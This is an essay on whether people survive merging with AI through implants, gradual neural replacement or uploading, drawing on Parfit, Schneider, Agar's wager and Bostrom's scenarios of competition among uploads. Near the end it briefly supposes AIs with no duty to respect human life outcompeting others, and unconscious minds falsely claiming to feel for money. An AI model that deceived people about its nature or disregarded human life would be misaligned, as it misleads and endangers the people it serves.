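Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Suppose a surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a different body, and either half can sustain the man's memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived. When both succeed, the two resulting people cannot both be him, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other, but it would be strange for him to regard the second success as death. He could therefore lose his identity and keep everything he had reason to care about. Parfit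 thought the same was true of replication, which he considered about as good as ordinary survival.

The argument from division does not extend to uploading, because each of the two people has half of the original brain and an upload has none of it. The philosopher Peter Unger holds that what matters is the survival of enough of the brain, and Parfit (1993) acknowledged that the argument is compatible with this view. To defend replication, Parfit also had to claim that only the effect matters, not its cause. He pointed out that losing one's eyes would be no great loss to someone who got another way of seeing just as well. A lecturer replies, in notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, that causes sometimes matter a great deal. For example, we care whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to spare our feelings.

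The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that copying someone's mind into a machine would not move the person there. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she discusses Jake Sullivan, the hero of a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour, so he pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake is still in the scanner afterwards, and he still has the tumour. The android takes over his property and legal identity, and he goes to live out his days in a colony on the moon. Schneider concludes that having Jake's mental pattern is not enough to make someone Jake. She argues that the real Jake is the man who follows a continuous path through space and time, from the scanner to the moon. If she is right, destroying him during the scan would have killed him without turning the android into Jake.

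Some enthusiasts share the doubt. The New Atlantis cites Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who thinks uploading won't work even though he belongs to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits. Kurzweil asked in Scientific American whether a copy of his mind would be him, since the old Ray would still exist in his own brain.

Schneider needs a different argument against neural replacement, because a patient whose neurons are replaced by chips one at a time stays in her skull, and her path through space is unbroken. Schneider argues instead that a person may depend on her living brain, in which case replacing too much of it would at some point kill her. Schneider calls this "brain drain". In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop that sells a package called Merge, which transfers a customer's mental functions to the cloud over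 five years. The customer might notice nothing wrong during the transfer and still not survive it.

### Whether gradual change helps

Supporters of neural replacement reply that ordinary brains also change their material. In a passage that Schneider quotes, Kurzweil wrote that neurons last a long time but replace all their molecules within a month, and he compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. He exaggerated, since a neuron keeps most of its DNA for life, but most of its proteins wear out, and nobody thinks a person dies as her cells replace them. Parfit gives the example of a wooden ship that workers repair from time to time in harbour. After fifty years none of the original wood is left, but it is still the same ship.

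However, a cell replaces a protein with another of the same kind, as the workers replace wood with wood. Replacing neurons with chips is more like turning the ship into a steel one while it floats. It might still be the same ship, but Parfit also observed that things differ in the changes they can survive. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is still the same animal, whereas an artist who paints over a self-portrait to make a portrait of his father has destroyed the original painting. The ordinary turnover of molecules never changes the kind of part, so we can't use it to determine which of these cases neural replacement resembles.

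It is also unclear why the pace of replacement should matter. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of one woman's brain every day for a hundred days, and all of another woman's brain in an afternoon. Both end up with the same chips in the same arrangement. On a bodily view, the first woman could survive and the second die, because each small replacement has time to become part of a working brain before the next. On Parfit's view, the pace could hardly matter, since both procedures preserve the same memories and character.

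Parfit considered a range of operations, from one that replaces none of his cells to one that replaces them all with exact duplicates. If he would survive the smallest and not the largest, then at some point replacing a few more cells would have to make the difference between life and death. He found this hard to believe. No one could discover such a point, because every patient would wake up believing that he was the original. Parfit concluded that in some of the middle cases there is no answer to whether he would survive. There may therefore be no exact amount of replacement that would kill a patient.

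The table applies the three views to the three ways of merging, on the assumption that chips can support consciousness.

| | Implant | Neural replacement | Scanning and uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily view | She survives | She survives at first, but perhaps not to the end | She dies |
| Psychological view | She survives unless it drastically changes her mind | She survives if her memories and character do | She survives if there is only one successor |
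| Parfit's view | Ordinary survival | There may be no definite answer, but it is about as good as survival | About as good as ordinary survival |

Implants are the safest way to merge on every view. Schneider still advises care with even a single chip, because nobody knows which parts of the brain matter most. Experience with implants for Parkinson's disease gives little reason to think that one device could end a life, but these implants stimulate the brain and do not replace any of it.

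### Agar's wager

Parfit could take his replicas' consciousness for granted because their brains are made of living cells, but nobody can assume that an upload would be conscious. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the decision to upload as a bet between Kurzweil, who expects uploads to think and feel, and Searle, who does not. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain, which leaves four outcomes.

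| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is her | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | She lives, with any enhancements that leave her brain intact, but misses greater ones | She lives, with the same enhancements, and avoids death |
| She uploads | She lives longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | She is dead, and a machine has taken her place |

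Agar modelled this on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternity in paradise makes it rational to believe in God. But uploading offers no infinite prize, so the probabilities matter. He suggests that even someone 80% sure Kurzweil is right should refuse, because a 20% chance of death is too high.

Whether that follows depends on how good each life would be. Let p be the probability that uploading kills her, U the value she puts on life as an upload, and B the value of the life she would otherwise have. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

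(1 − p) × U > B.

At 20%, life as an upload has to be more than 1.25 times as good as the alternative. If she cared only about how long she lived and expected 1,000 years with her brain intact, she would need to expect more than 1,250 as an upload. The promise of a much longer life could easily meet that condition.

Agar replies that enormous benefits are worth less to us than their size suggests. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million both pay $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live much longer, avoid disease and learn languages easily, and they may have few desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. This argument is plausible for intelligence but less convincing for extra years of life, which most people can imagine wanting.

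Agar also claims at one point that the wager requires only some chance that Searle is right. In *Searle's wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy objected that a rule against anything that might cause death would forbid too much to be a useful guide, since even driving to work carries some risk of death. Agar grants in his paper that a tiny probability would not be enough, so his case depends on the risk being substantial.

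The wager also leaves out the possibility that the upload would be conscious but be someone else, as Schneider believes. If the upload has an 80% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 50% chance of being the person who uploaded, that person's chance of survival falls to 40%, and their life as an upload has to be 2.5 times as good. An upload could also fare worse than a dead person. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a reader passed on the warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies.

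Agar counts neural replacement as uploading once chips, rather than neurons, perform most of a person's mental functions. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took Agar's argument to cover only scanning. Agar has no objection to implants or to replacing peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, so a cautious patient could stop there. But she would get no warning if she went too far, because she would not notice her mind shrinking as long as she could do everything she used to do. Agar compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name she has forgotten.

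### People with less to lose

For a woman with a month to live, B is very small and almost any chance of survival justifies the bet. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to be rare. He thinks medicine will probably reach "longevity escape velocity" before anyone can upload. This is the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey's term for the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Candidates for uploading would then be healthy people with perhaps a thousand years ahead of them. But neither is possible yet, and Agar's only reason for expecting this order is that uploading looks harder.

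The exception matters more because current methods of mapping a brain's wiring need a dead brain. If Searle is right, someone who agrees to a scan after her death loses only money, unless preserving the brain well means starting before she would otherwise have died. A reader of *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind* on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly called a simulated successor the "second-best case scenario" after staying alive. Schneider told Horgan that if she had a month to live she might take a chance on some brain chips, although she was convinced that uploading would create only a double.

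The bet also looks different to someone who cares mainly about her projects. Parfit (1987) imagined being told that his replica would look after his children and write the book he had planned, and that his friends might never know the difference. To her, even death followed by an unconscious successor is not a total loss. If that outcome is worth half as much to her as living on with her brain, a 20% risk of it is acceptable once life as an upload is 1.125 times as good as that life, instead of 1.25 times. How much this should comfort her depends on the project, because a machine that feels nothing could finish her book and pay her children's school fees but could not love the children.

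She might prefer a scan that leaves her brain intact, so that a copy could work on her projects while she went on living. Agar advises against this too, because he doubts that people could live safely beside uploads whose powers kept growing. Francis Fukuyama, a critic of enhancement, argues that liberal democracy depends on citizens being roughly equal in ability. The sociologist James Hughes replies that a democracy can give all persons equal rights however much their powers differ. Agar thinks this might work while the gap is moderate and steady, but not if it widens without limit.

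*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey, found that beliefs about an afterlife and a sense of meaning in life predicted approval of mind uploading. Its participants read a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The survey used a story in which the body dies so that no one would imagine two copies of the same mind. It therefore doesn't show how many participants would still have approved if the original man had stayed alive and conscious.

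### The body, attachments and death

An implant leaves the body as it is, and so does neural replacement, provided the chips still respond to nerves and hormones. An upload has only a simulated body or a robot. David Lawrence, in *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, argues that this matters little. He regards the body as a conduit for experience, like a wire in a circuit, which would still carry the signal if it were made of a different alloy, though the signal might change slightly.

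The comparison suits hearing better than hunger or fear. If Seth is right that emotions come from the brain's predictions about the state of its body, the body is the subject of the signal as well as its carrier. Without a simulated heart and gut, an upload might then find that her emotions fade or change unpredictably. Lawrence could answer that engineers might supply these. She would still need a body, but not her original one, which is close to what he claims.

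Agar is more concerned about attachments. He suspects most parents would be as chilled to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they will be unable to protect them. Someone who became vastly more intelligent might lose interest in the people and causes she had wanted the intelligence for. People's concerns also change as they grow up, and few adults wish they still cared about what mattered to them at six. But growing up takes years, and most people go through it alongside their friends.

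Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that before changing herself, a person could give trusted friends the power to reverse the change if they judged that her earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of herself to do this. The arrangement might also work for an implant that surgeons can switch off or remove, but it would be of little use after neural replacement, because the old neurons would be gone.

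Some critics think mortality is worth keeping. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would become tedious once it ran out of new challenges. Schneider, who was his student, doubts that anyone can predict how it would feel, and says she would love to find out after two million years. Uploading would let people live very long lives without obliging them to live forever. But an upload can be sure of being able to end her life only if she can delete her backups, which may belong to someone else.

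Other people do not mind whether they survive, as long as something better does. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, as the title *Mind Children* suggests, and was content for them to inherit the future. Kurzweil describes machines as the next product of evolution, created through people. But machines would not be worthy heirs just because people created them or because they outcompeted people. Bostrom points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody should call that a good outcome. He agrees with Moravec that being made of silicon makes no fundamental moral difference, and thinks that what matters is whether the heirs are conscious and have lives worth living.

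### When a company maintains part of the mind

An implant that sends signals out of the brain gives its maker access to them, and one that stimulates the brain can also influence what the user thinks or feels. Schneider told Horgan that, without new laws, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and dictators would have "the ultimate mind control device". In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she argues that individuals and cultures, not AI companies, should decide the future of the mind. Today's implants are far from being able to do these things, but Jiang warns that a good decoder could pick up words the user didn't mean to share, which suggests that privacy will get harder to protect as the devices improve.

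Dependence on the maker is already a problem. About 350 blind people had received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight when it ran short of money and stopped supporting the implants around 2020, leaving some people with devices that nobody could repair. Losing an implant usually returns the user to roughly her earlier condition. But a patient who had replaced half her brain would suffer massive brain damage if the chips failed, and an upload would stop running. The company could charge almost anything for maintenance because the customer could not refuse. She would need the right to switch providers, which a privacy law would not give her, and hardware standard enough to make switching practical.

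An upload also depends on whoever runs the computer not to copy, alter or delete her without consent, and that operator could have commercial reasons to do all three. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes how an employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task. The copy would never be tired or distracted, and the employer could delete it when it finished. This practice works best with emulations that do not object to deletion, so employers would have a reason to select them.

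### What competition could remove

Even if uploads survived the transfer and controlled their own minds, competition among them could eliminate things people value. Bostrom's 2004 essay describes how this could happen without anyone intending it.

In one scenario, an upload who is bad at arithmetic rents a module, a separate piece of mental machinery that someone else has trained. Others rent modules for language, and later for managing their money and making decisions about their lives. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more customers and so earn more. Uploads who do their own thinking lose business to those who rent modules. In the end the economy might consist of modules exchanging results, with no whole minds left and perhaps no consciousness anywhere. Such a society could be immensely rich, but nobody would be there to benefit. Chalmers's argument that a silicon copy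 would be conscious does not show that consciousness would survive this process, because outsourcing changes the organisation that the argument depends on.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing but work. People enjoy music, friendship and jokes partly because being able to enjoy them helped their ancestors, and it may not help uploads.

The result would be the same even if each upload chose freely. Suppose that 1% of uploads outsource everything and their wealth grows 10% a year, while the rest spend more on leisure and their wealth grows 5% a year. The outsourcers would own half of all wealth after about 99 years, and 99% of it after about 198. By then the others would be more than 15,000 times richer than when they started, if growth could continue that long, so their share could shrink without their dying out. Bostrom still considers this outcome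 a disaster, because the outsourcers would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Once there were no new resources to claim, the others might also find it hard to keep what they had.

The present is a poor guide to whether this would happen. Bostrom notes that few people try to have as many descendants as possible, for instance by donating to as many sperm banks as they can, and children take years to grow up. For these reasons, economies have been able to grow faster than populations. An upload can copy itself in moments, so those that wanted the most copies could soon outnumber the rest.

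Kaj Sotala extends the argument to artificial minds in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He suggests that AIs with no duty to respect human life might outcompete AIs that have one, and compares the winners to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied the genetic material of a virus in test tubes, where it no longer had to infect anything. Shorter strands copied faster, and the molecule soon lost more than four-fifths of its length. But selection removed only what was useless in a test tube, and nobody knows whether consciousness or enjoyment would be useless in an economy of uploads.

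Bostrom acknowledges that mental modules may work well only when fitted to each other, in which case the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. Enjoyment might also make people better workers. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, he warns against assuming that uploads would hate constant work because we would. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the same book, adds that employers would probably copy people who like working, and that uploads would be free of some current causes of unhappiness, such as injury. Even if uploads enjoyed their work, they would still have lost most of what people now do for pleasure.

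Art and humour might persist as ways of showing off, much as the peacock's tail persists because only a healthy bird can survive with such a handicap. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough to preserve them. Uploads do not need to attract mates, and they could prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. They might also choose displays with little value in themselves. He cites the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying great amounts of wealth.

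If competition does tend to remove valued traits, Bostrom suggests that a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people want to preserve, while still allowing outsourcing where it is most productive. He gives several reasons not to leave this to the market. Powerful outsourcers might steal from those who don't outsource or get laws changed in their own favour, and people's values might drift over time. Everyone might also want worthwhile lives to continue into the distant future but leave it to others to pay for them.

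A single country could not do this for long, because the tax would make it less productive than its rivals. Bostrom therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. It could leave most of life alone as long as it prevented the kinds of competition that threatened its purpose.

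Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and does not claim that his scenarios will probably happen. He also discusses an alternative in which uploads who value leisure form permanent alliances with more productive ones and share in their victory. But he thinks this would be dangerous and use a lot of resources, and the winning alliance would amount to a singleton anyway. His later book, *Deep Utopia*, examines a much happier outcome. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, machines in that outcome do all economically valuable work at almost no cost, and people are free to do other things.

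A singleton would also have to know which minds were conscious before it could protect them by taxing unconscious minds and subsidising conscious ones. Officials could measure an upload's hours of leisure, but consciousness would be harder to verify because unconscious minds would have a strong financial reason to claim that they could feel.
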